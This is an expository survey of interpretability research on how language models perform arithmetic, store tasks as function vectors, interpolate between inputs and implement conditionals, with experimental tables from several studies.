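| Score | 4 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 2 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the right one, and the circles alone cannot distinguish numbers 100 apart. Actual errors fit this pattern, since Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were multiples of 10. A missed carry would also produce an error of 10, though, so these errors do not rule out the school method.

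Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J with activation patching. They ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The table compares this with patching in the real activation, either whole or reduced to the nine directions in which the activations vary most.

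| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect for addition and 95% for subtraction, but only about two thirds for the other two tasks, so the model must also represent numbers in ways the formula leaves out.

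In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 do the addition by combining the two helices into one, but they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

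### Rough size and last digit in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36+59. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers whose features are easier to interpret than neurons, and measured how much each feature influenced others.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digit: a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for answers that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer without a carry as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

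The features for pairs of last digits work like entries in a small table of digit sums. The model's architecture explains why it needs such entries. A feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers before it applies its nonlinear function, so its total input $f$ satisfies

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature is active whenever $f$ is positive. If it is active for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. Therefore no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model has to detect particular pairs first and then group those with the same sum.

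The researchers checked these paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6+6, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36, because the journal's first volume came out in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

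When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but tracing the answer in that conversation showed the same paths as before. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add by having its weights adjusted until the answers are right. Nothing in training makes the explanation match the method, so the explanation is poor evidence of what the model did.

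### One mechanism described at several levels

The three accounts are more compatible than their names suggest. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with that representation. On a circle with period 100, a wave that peaks at 165 is above 0.59 from 150 to 180. A neuron with its threshold at that level would look like a range neuron for results between 150 and 180. It would also respond to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless the linear part of the helix or a slower wave excluded them. A neuron for even numbers responds to a wave with period 2, and the features for last digits in Claude correspond to the circle with period 10.

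*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this link. It reports 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in addition across several tasks. These neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum for a wave with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

The accounts still differ in some details. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders on division by 3, 7 and 13, but the helix has no circles with those periods. Some important features in Claude respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, which waves describe poorly. Attention mainly handles the fast waves in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, while the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are in a feed-forward layer. Baeumel and others, cited in *Close enough?* (2026), found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that represent a three-digit number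 as a single token.

Different models may have learned different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch to add. When answers took several tokens, the models had to work out remainders and learned circular representations. When each answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation they learned depended on the optimiser.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe rotation on the helix as an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use one. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. An algorithm is valuable because it applies to many kinds of input, produces intermediate values that other steps can use, and gives correct answers for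 larger numbers. It is more useful to ask whether the mechanism has these properties than what to call it.

### Months, word problems and code

Calendar questions test whether a model reuses addition and whether it computes intermediate values. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this instead of rotating around a circle of 12 months, even though it represents months on such a circle.

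The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the activations that represent each sum, then patched them between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to other questions about months, and activations from the August question made it answer "14" to an unrelated addition problem. The search used only linear maps, which makes a spurious match less likely. Probes trained only on addition could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold.

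The intermediate sum was often right even when the answer was wrong. When the model got a months question wrong, patching from that question into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For twenty months after October, for example, the model added correctly but failed to convert 30 into a month. Patching the August question raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, as the scores in the table above would predict if the model used the circles without a reliable signal for the hundreds.

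*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) overstates this mechanism's reliability when it calls it a truly general and reliable algorithm. The mechanism is general in that it serves several tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 82% of the months questions correctly even when it had to add no more than 12 months, and the experiments involved small sums.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. On addition and subtraction, Llama 3 8B retained almost its full performance when they fixed all neurons in the later layers at their averages except the shared ones among the top 100 to 500 per layer. Disabling the shared neurons quickly reduced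 performance, while disabling the same number of random ones had little effect.

When the model got a calculation right as code or a word problem but wrong as symbols, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. This is weaker evidence of shared computation than it seems, because the activations in these layers may already contain the finished answer. The shared neurons' roles also matched only partly. On average, 30.6% of them fit exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, although most of the types overlapped.

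If the task determines which circuit a model uses, the same expression should activate different circuits for different tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested this in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit for writing "2 * 1 + 3" out in words overlapped little with the one for calculating it.

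Circuits for grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", were of little use for arithmetic, and vice versa. But in Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the circuit for writing out expressions could also calculate reasonably well, probably because it included connections that its own task did not need. The study used only one method to identify circuits and mainly examined the first token of each answer.

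Kisako and colleagues tested whether the circuit for calculating an expression could also find which part to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in "6 + 2 * 5". It could not fully do so, and they suggest that models may compute several terms at once instead of working through the expression in order. However, Anthropic's researchers found an intermediate result when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but also activated features that used the 9 to reach 27.

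### Larger numbers

Most of these experiments used numbers small enough to fit in one token. With longer numbers, many models write the answer one digit at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. The school method starts from the right, but a model writes the leftmost digit first, so each pass has to work out the carry from columns the model has not yet written.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential for each position $p$ from the column sums $r$ to its right:

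$$\Phi_p=\frac{r_{p+1}}{10}+\frac{r_{p+2}}{100}+\dots$$

The true carry is the carry potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the total of 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents the potential itself, with some noise, and then rounds it down to get the carry. In 133 + 233 + 333, the potential for the hundreds is 0.99, so the carry should be 0. An error of just over 0.01 would make the carry 1 and the answer 799 instead of 699. The model's wrong answers fit this account. They were typically off by one in a single digit and occurred mostly where the potential was close to a whole number.

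The evidence comes mainly from probes and from maps of the last layer's activations, so it is less direct than evidence from the patching experiments. But the researchers could correct many wrong digits by decoding the column sum and the carry potential separately and checking whether they agreed. A continuous carry resembles Claude's rough estimate of size more than the whole-number carry taught in school.

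Transformers can learn to carry exactly if their training requires it. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained only to add multi-digit numbers. The researchers verified its whole method, then inserted it into a larger untrained network, which reused the smaller model's circuits when learning both addition and subtraction.

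*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication also represents the carry explicitly if the problems are suitably formatted. It attributes the heuristics in large models to training data that never required them to carry systematically. This is plausible because failing to carry barely raises the average loss (see the section on compression).

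## Functions stored as vectors

A model uses the same weights to add numbers, translate a word or form a plural, so its activations must determine which of these it does. In his October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet describes a language model as a database of millions of "vector programs" and a prompt as a query that retrieves one of them.

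Chollet starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google model that represented words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point near "queen", so a fixed offset worked as a function from male nouns to female ones. Chollet argues that large language models contain far more complex functions. In his example, the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", "rewrite" and "in the style of" are the key that selects a function, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* quotes a post in which Chollet describes these functions as a by-product of compressing language.

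In the essay, Chollet claims that models store functions as well as facts, and that a prompt works like an address for them. He also claims that the store is continuous, so a slightly different prompt selects a slightly different function and a model can interpolate between functions. These claims could be true or false separately. Chollet later added explicitly that a model cannot build new programs this way for tasks unlike those it has learned. He offers the database only as a mental model, but researchers have tested most of its parts.

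### One set of weights, many mappings

We can write the idea as

$$y=f_\theta(x;v)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, $x$ for the input and $v$ for an activation vector that the model computes from the rest of the prompt. For each value of $v$, the same weights give a different function of $x$.

Two neurons are enough for an example. Let $x$ be a number from 0 to 10, and let

$$n_1=\max(0,\,x-10(1-v)),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\,x-10v),\qquad y=2n_1+3n_2$$

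If $v=1$, neuron $n_2$ stays at zero and the network doubles $x$. If $v=0$, neuron $n_1$ stays at zero and the network triples $x$. With the same weights, an input of 8 gives 16 when $v=1$ and 24 when $v=0$.

With $v=0.9$, an input of 8 gives 14, close to the 16 that doubling would give. At $v=0.5$, halfway between the two functions, an input of 8 gives 15 and an input of 4 gives 0. No setting of $v$ makes this network multiply by 2.5. Continuity therefore guarantees only that a small enough change in $v$ changes the function a little. Whether intermediate values of $v$ produce useful functions depends on what the network has learned.

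A program's source text differs from such a vector in more than its format. Here is a function that returns the capital of the last country in a list:

```
def last_capital(countries):
    return capital(countries[-1])
```

A reader of the code for `last_capital` can see its two steps, test each one separately, or replace `capital` with another function. A vector that selects the same task in a language model is a list of thousands of numbers with no marked steps, and it has no effect without the weights that respond to it, so it resembles the function's name more than its code.

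### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Two groups found such vectors in 2023 by studying prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded each attention head's output at the last token and averaged it over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They ran the model on these shuffled prompts, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

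In GPT-J, they selected the 10 of 448 heads with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

They used prompts that contained only a query word and added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities.

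| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test included only words that the model had answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. With the vector and no examples, GPT-J got 83% of capital cities right but only 20% of past tenses. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

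Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced the whole activation instead of adding to it. They gave the model examples of a task followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and inserted the saved vector at the arrow. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy reached with examples, compared with 10% to 20% for the query alone. The second prompt contained no examples, so a single vector must have carried most of the information needed from them.

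The inserted vector can even override examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of past tenses but inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. However, the tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and the experiments do not show how later layers use the vector.

### What the vector contributes

A function vector is more than a word2vec-style offset. If adding one offset turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would give back the original word, so the offset would have to be zero. The function vector for antonyms must therefore work through the later nonlinear layers. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted in late layers.

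The vector also does more than raise the scores of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for plurals directly into token scores, the top tokens were plural nouns, such as "cards" and "helmets". But vectors built to give the same top 100 tokens worked much worse than the originals. For capitalising words, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 5.7%.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that an inserted task vector acts like a single representative example. If so, the model must still infer the task from the vector, much as it would from one pair of words, and the vector is more like condensed data than the name of a stored function. The equation $f_\theta(x;v)$ fits both interpretations of the vector, so the insertion experiments do not show which is correct.

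*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch develop such vectors only with certain input formats and enough capacity. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors mostly came from the colon just before an answer. It also reports that in Gemma 3 models, function vectors did not make the model perform a task when the prompt contained no examples.

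### Adding functions together

If vectors had parts that correspond to steps, we could combine them without writing new examples. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for the capital of the last country in a list from vectors for three other tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that transforms it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving the parts for "last" and "capital". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent on five such tasks. The two vector methods used prompts without examples.

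| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples | Vector built by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |

For capital cities, the sum worked better than showing the model ten examples. For French, it almost completely failed, although GPT-J could do the task. Only some vectors seem to separate into reusable parts, and there is no way to tell which from the numbers alone.

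Attention heads offer a clearer case, because we can derive what addition should do. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a Llama model with 70 billion weights finds a certain kind of item in a list, such as the fruit. In certain heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the test "is this a fruit?" and the keys represent what each item is. The researchers inserted the queries from a prompt about finding fruit into a prompt about finding a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list in 86% of cases.

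Heads found with such objects also worked for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). The heads that produce function vectors are different ones, and they had almost no effect in this test.

Adding the queries for two tests gives each item the sum of two scores:

$$(q_1+q_2)\cdot k=q_1\cdot k+q_2\cdot k$$

Suppose an item scores 4 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If the tests are "fruit" and "vehicle", an apple and a bus each score 4 and a chair scores 0, so the head selects items that are a fruit or a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model followed this combined test in 65% of cases. But because the scores are added, an item that passed both tests would score 8, whereas "or" in a program gives the same result for one pass or two.

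The model can also perform the same task in another way. When the question came before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect because the model had already marked matching items while reading them. Planting such a mark on a different item made the model choose that item, which confirmed this explanation. A test that moves one vector can therefore miss a function that the model performs in another way.

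In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable steps in long written solutions. They took activations from Microsoft's Phi-4 as it worked on problems such as finding a short route through several cities, grouped them into 50 clusters, and labelled the clusters by the text the model was writing. To get a vector for each cluster, they averaged the outputs of the same 35 attention heads over the tokens in that cluster. Adding the vector for "go to the nearest city" raised the share of routes built that way by up to 56%. Adding a vector for checking results increased the number of words about verification more than sevenfold.

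These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, and they were not fully separate. The nearest-city vector also raised the number of different routes by up to 72%, a side effect that calling a function in a program would not have. In a simpler task, the researchers added together two vectors, one for finding the end of a path and one for comparing rewards. With the combined vector and no examples, Llama 3 8B found the end point with the highest reward almost as often as it did with examples. The method failed in some of the other models they tried.

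### Where transfer fails

Function vectors vary with the prompts they are taken from, whereas a function in a program does the same thing wherever we call it with the same inputs. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) took vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and causes, from English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, two vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different relations in the same format were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

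The researchers then added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts promoted French words instead, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors evidently encoded the answer's language or format as well as the antonym relation.

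Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 or 35 points, depending on the source format. But they usually had weaker effects than function vectors from a matching format, and almost none in prompts without examples. The two selection methods shared none of their top five heads in any of four models. The models therefore represent "opposite" independently of format, but rely mostly on other heads to produce the answer.

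Smaller changes to the prompt reduce accuracy much less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that antonym vectors in Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of 73.8% with the wording they came from and 74.4% with other wordings. The largest loss was about 18 points, for translation into Spanish. These tests changed the prompt's style, for example from a question to a formal statement, whereas multiple-choice questions change the form of a correct answer. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that a vector taken from translating English into one language also raised the rank of the correct words for other target languages. This suggests that the vector represents translation in general, although a correct word can rise in rank without becoming the model's answer.

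### Between two inputs

Chollet's claim about interpolation is harder to test, because prompts consist of separate tokens. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, gave models inputs that no text can produce. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 8B whether the result was red. The answer shifted smoothly from yes to no, while the model treated every mixture as a fruit. The model answered "green" when asked for the most common colour of mixtures near the middle.

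We would expect the smooth shift, because the network is built of continuous operations. The sensible answers in between are more surprising, since the model had never encountered such inputs in training. But "green" is not a blend of red and yellow, so, as with the two-neuron network above, we could not have predicted the model's behavior between the two inputs by averaging its answers to them.

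The researchers also varied how long a token lasts. They multiplied each token's attention weight by a duration $d_j$, which is 1 in normal text:

$$a_j=\frac{d_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_m d_m\,e^{s_m}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the usual query-key score. As the four tokens in "apple apple apple apple" were shortened, Llama 3 8B counted four apples, then three, two and one. If models treated tokens strictly as separate symbols, the answer would have stayed at four. Across 200 such problems, models gave nearly three distinct answers per problem, 190% more than the single answer expected on that assumption. With shortened sentences, the figure was 205%.

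Halving a token's duration has the same effect on attention as lowering its score by 0.69. Scores vary by that much in ordinary text, so half a word is a less unusual input than it sounds. The experiments also mix inputs rather than functions, so they give more support to Chollet's claim that nearby prompts give similar results than to the claim that useful new programs lie between old ones.

### Searching a space of programs

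Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, built a network around a continuous space of programs. An encoder turns a few pairs of inputs and outputs into a vector $z$, and a decoder applies that vector to a new input. If the decoder does not reproduce the given pairs, the system keeps its weights fixed and searches for a better vector by gradient ascent:

$$z'=\arg\max_z\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

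In one task, each program pastes a particular pattern into a grid at a marked position. On patterns unlike those in training, the system's initial guesses were never right, but after 100 steps of search it solved 88% of the problems. Another method, which adjusted all the weights for each problem, never solved more than 2%. Gradient search can work only if nearby vectors give similar programs, so this network learned a continuous store of the kind Chollet describes. The store also contained programs for new patterns.

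The results were weaker on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. On puzzles unlike its training data, the network solved 7.75% with little search and 15.5% with more. Adjusting all the weights gave about the same result at the largest computing budgets.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, the Neural Language Interpreter, which represents a program as a sequence of discrete codes from a vocabulary it learns. A second network executes the codes in order, applying each to the result of the previous one. The researchers trained this system and several rivals on simple operations on sequences of 20 items, then tested them on new combinations. The table shows the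 percentage of correct answers. All four methods scored 100% on programs like those in training.

| Test | Examples in context | Continuous space, with search | Interpreter, no search | Interpreter, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 6 to 10 places, after training on 1 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 99 |
| Shifts of 1 to 3 places, after training on 7 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Two operations in a row, after training on single ones | 13 | 29 | 17 | 91 |

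The interpreter can perform longer shifts by combining learned codes. Code 231 moves the sequence one place to the left, and code 476 moves it two. For a shift of eight places, which never occurred in training, the search found a program with four copies of 231 and two of 476. In the continuous system, a single vector has to select the whole shift, and the decoder had never learned to shift by eight.

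Discrete codes alone did not solve the problem. A version of the older system with discrete codes but no step-by-step execution scored 1%, 0% and 20% on the same tests, even with search. Removing step-by-step execution from the interpreter, or making its programs or intermediate results continuous, cut its average score from 97% to between 1% and 5%. The search is still continuous. It starts with mixtures of codes and moves to single codes, much as Transformer Programs do in training.

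On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs, the interpreter did better on longer programs and new combinations of concepts, while the continuous system did better when concepts changed order or acquired new operations. The interpreter also cannot branch, and it has no single operation for "shift by $k$" that takes $k$ as an input. The results show a weakness of choosing a whole program with one vector, but these are small, purpose-built networks, and large language models may not share it.

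### The limit on novelty

In the 2023 essay, Chollet wrote that interpolation lets users retrieve more from a model than its training put in, though not all of it is accurate. In a later post, he argued that language models can retrieve memorised templates, such as the method for solving $ax+b=c$, and adapt them slightly by interpolation, but cannot on their own assemble a new program from known parts to solve an unfamiliar kind of task. He made an exception for models that work inside a search process.

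This is partly true by definition, because in a single forward pass with fixed weights, a model can compute only the functions $f_\theta(\cdot\,;v)$ for the vectors $v$ it can reach. The dispute is about how many useful functions that set contains, and continuity does not settle it. The small network that adds on a circle computes with continuous cosines, yet it correctly adds nearly all pairs that were not in its training data. Some of the transformers that Huang and colleagues translated into code could process strings three times as long as any in training.

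Chollet's example was addition, and the post put models' accuracy on new numbers at about 70%. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL from the previous section got 99.7% of unseen sums right, although only for numbers up to 260. The distinction between retrieving and assembling is also less clear than Chollet's argument requires. GPT-J found the capital of the last country more often when given a sum of three vectors than when given ten examples. Its weights could evidently carry out the combined task, even though the examples often didn't elicit it.

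Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure adaptation to new tasks separately from memorised skill. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on it, at a cost that Macfarlane and Bonnet put at $200 per task. That is strong evidence against the general claim that systems based on language models cannot handle novel problems. It does not refute the narrower claim about single forward passes, because o3-preview writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Chollet could count that as search. If so, the limit applies to one forward pass and not to the way people now use these models on hard problems.

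## Conditionals and variables in a continuous network

Programs choose between actions with conditionals and store intermediate results in named variables. A transformer has neither built in, so it has to make them out of vectors, attention and neurons. It can do this exactly for some inputs but only approximately for others, and long prompts are the hardest case.

### A conditional made of two neurons

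Let $c$ be 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not, and let $a$ and $b$ be numbers between 0 and $M$. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Two neurons can then compute "if $c$ then $a$ else $b$":

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a-M(1-c)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-Mc)$$

If $c=1$, the second neuron receives $b-M$, which is never positive, so it outputs zero and only $a$ gets through. If $c=0$, the first neuron outputs zero and only $b$ gets through. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives this construction for numbers between 0 and 1, adapted from earlier proofs about what transformers can compute. The network in the previous section that doubled or tripled a number used the same gate.

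The table shows the output for $M=10$ and three pairs of values.

| $c$ | $a=9,\ b=2$ | $a=8,\ b=6$ | $a=5,\ b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When $c$ is 0.5, both neurons subtract 5. The result is between the two branches' values in the first column but below both in the other two. The gate also fails if a value exceeds the limit. For example, with $a=12$, $b=2$ and $c=0$, the first neuron outputs 2 instead of 0, so the final output is 4 instead of 2.

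A Python program containing `a() if c else b()` runs only one of the two functions, so if `c` is true, it doesn't matter whether `b()` would take an hour or divide by zero. The network has to compute both $a$ and $b$ before the gate suppresses one, so it does the same amount of computation whichever one it keeps. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because they skip some of their feed-forward weights for each token.

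The condition itself is also a problem, because a comparison such as "greater than 5" jumps from 0 to 1 and a network of continuous functions cannot jump. It can only climb a ramp:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6)$$

This gives 0 for every number up to 5 and 1 for every number from 6 upwards, so it is exact for whole numbers. But for 5.5 it gives 0.5, and the gate then returns one of the odd values in the bottom row of the table. Larger weights make the ramp steeper but don't turn it into a step.

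If every condition is already exactly 0 or 1, a single feed-forward layer can compute any logical combination of them. The simplest method Yang and colleagues give uses one neuron for each possible set of values, so ten conditions need 1,024 neurons. This is a lookup table for a conditional, practical only for a few conditions.

People have used parts like these to build complete instructions into transformer weights by hand. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) constructs an instruction that jumps to another line of a program if a stored number is zero or less. If the stored number is an integer $x$, the transformer computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is 1 if the jump should happen and 0 otherwise. Such constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

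### Following a rule in the prompt

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studies how trained models follow conditionals such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contains the rule, eight examples and a new number. The model has to test the number and then produce the matching word, and the paper investigates whether these two steps happen in separate places.

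The condition and the answer normally change together. If the rule gives "dog" for numbers greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, an activation that affects the answer could represent either the condition or the answer itself. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two by adding a swapped rule, under which large numbers give "cat" and small ones give "dog". They started from a prompt with the normal rule and a large number, for which the answer is "dog", and patched in the last token's activation from another prompt, one layer at a time. The table shows what the model should then answer.

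| Prompt that supplies the activation | Condition there | Answer there | If the layer holds the condition | If the layer holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, small number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the activations in layers 20 to 22 behaved like the condition's truth value. Inserting "false" from the swapped rule changed the answer in at least 97% of cases, and inserting "true" never did. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the model followed the answer word in 99% of cases. The condition seems to form first at the number's position, where patches had the most effect around layers 14 and 15, and to reach the last token later.

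Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, and translated the rule and the examples into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping the numbers and answer words the same. Before the experiment, they set a criterion for whether a layer holds the condition separately from the answer. The layer they selected met it in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where a patch changed the answer 57% of the time and the criterion required at least 60%. A slightly earlier layer met the criterion.

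In Gemma 3 4B, such layers also appeared for rules about other thresholds, about whether a number is 2, 3, 5 or 7, and about whether a letter is a vowel. A rule with three possible answers gave the same pattern.

The layer might instead hold the number itself, which later layers then compare with 5. One could test this by inserting the activation for 6, taken from a prompt with the threshold 5, into a prompt with the number 8 and the threshold 7. The answer should stay "dog" if the activation means "true" and change to "cat" if it means "6". The researchers did not run this test, but they found that changing a single learned direction for the condition produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. This makes a plain copy of the number less likely.

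They then looked for a switch that selects between the two answers. At the layer where the answer word appears, distributed alignment search found a direction that exchanged "dog" and "cat" in all the test prompts. A switch in a program would work for any pair of words, but in each of the three models this direction exchanged "fox" and "owl" in at most about 1% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, the direction still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it depends on the words and not on the language around them.

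A single direction trained on both "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" worked perfectly for those two pairs but still failed for "fox"/"owl". Without tests on other pairs, the perfect score on the first pair would have looked like proof of a general switch.

However, the missing switch is not evidence against a gate. In the two-neuron conditional, $c$ can select between any pair of values, but only the selected value remains after the gate. If a language model used such a gate, we would expect its earlier layers to hold a condition and its later layers to hold a particular word, which is the pattern Thavarasa and Sukumar observed. Their results are compatible with a gate, but they do not identify the heads or neurons that would form one.

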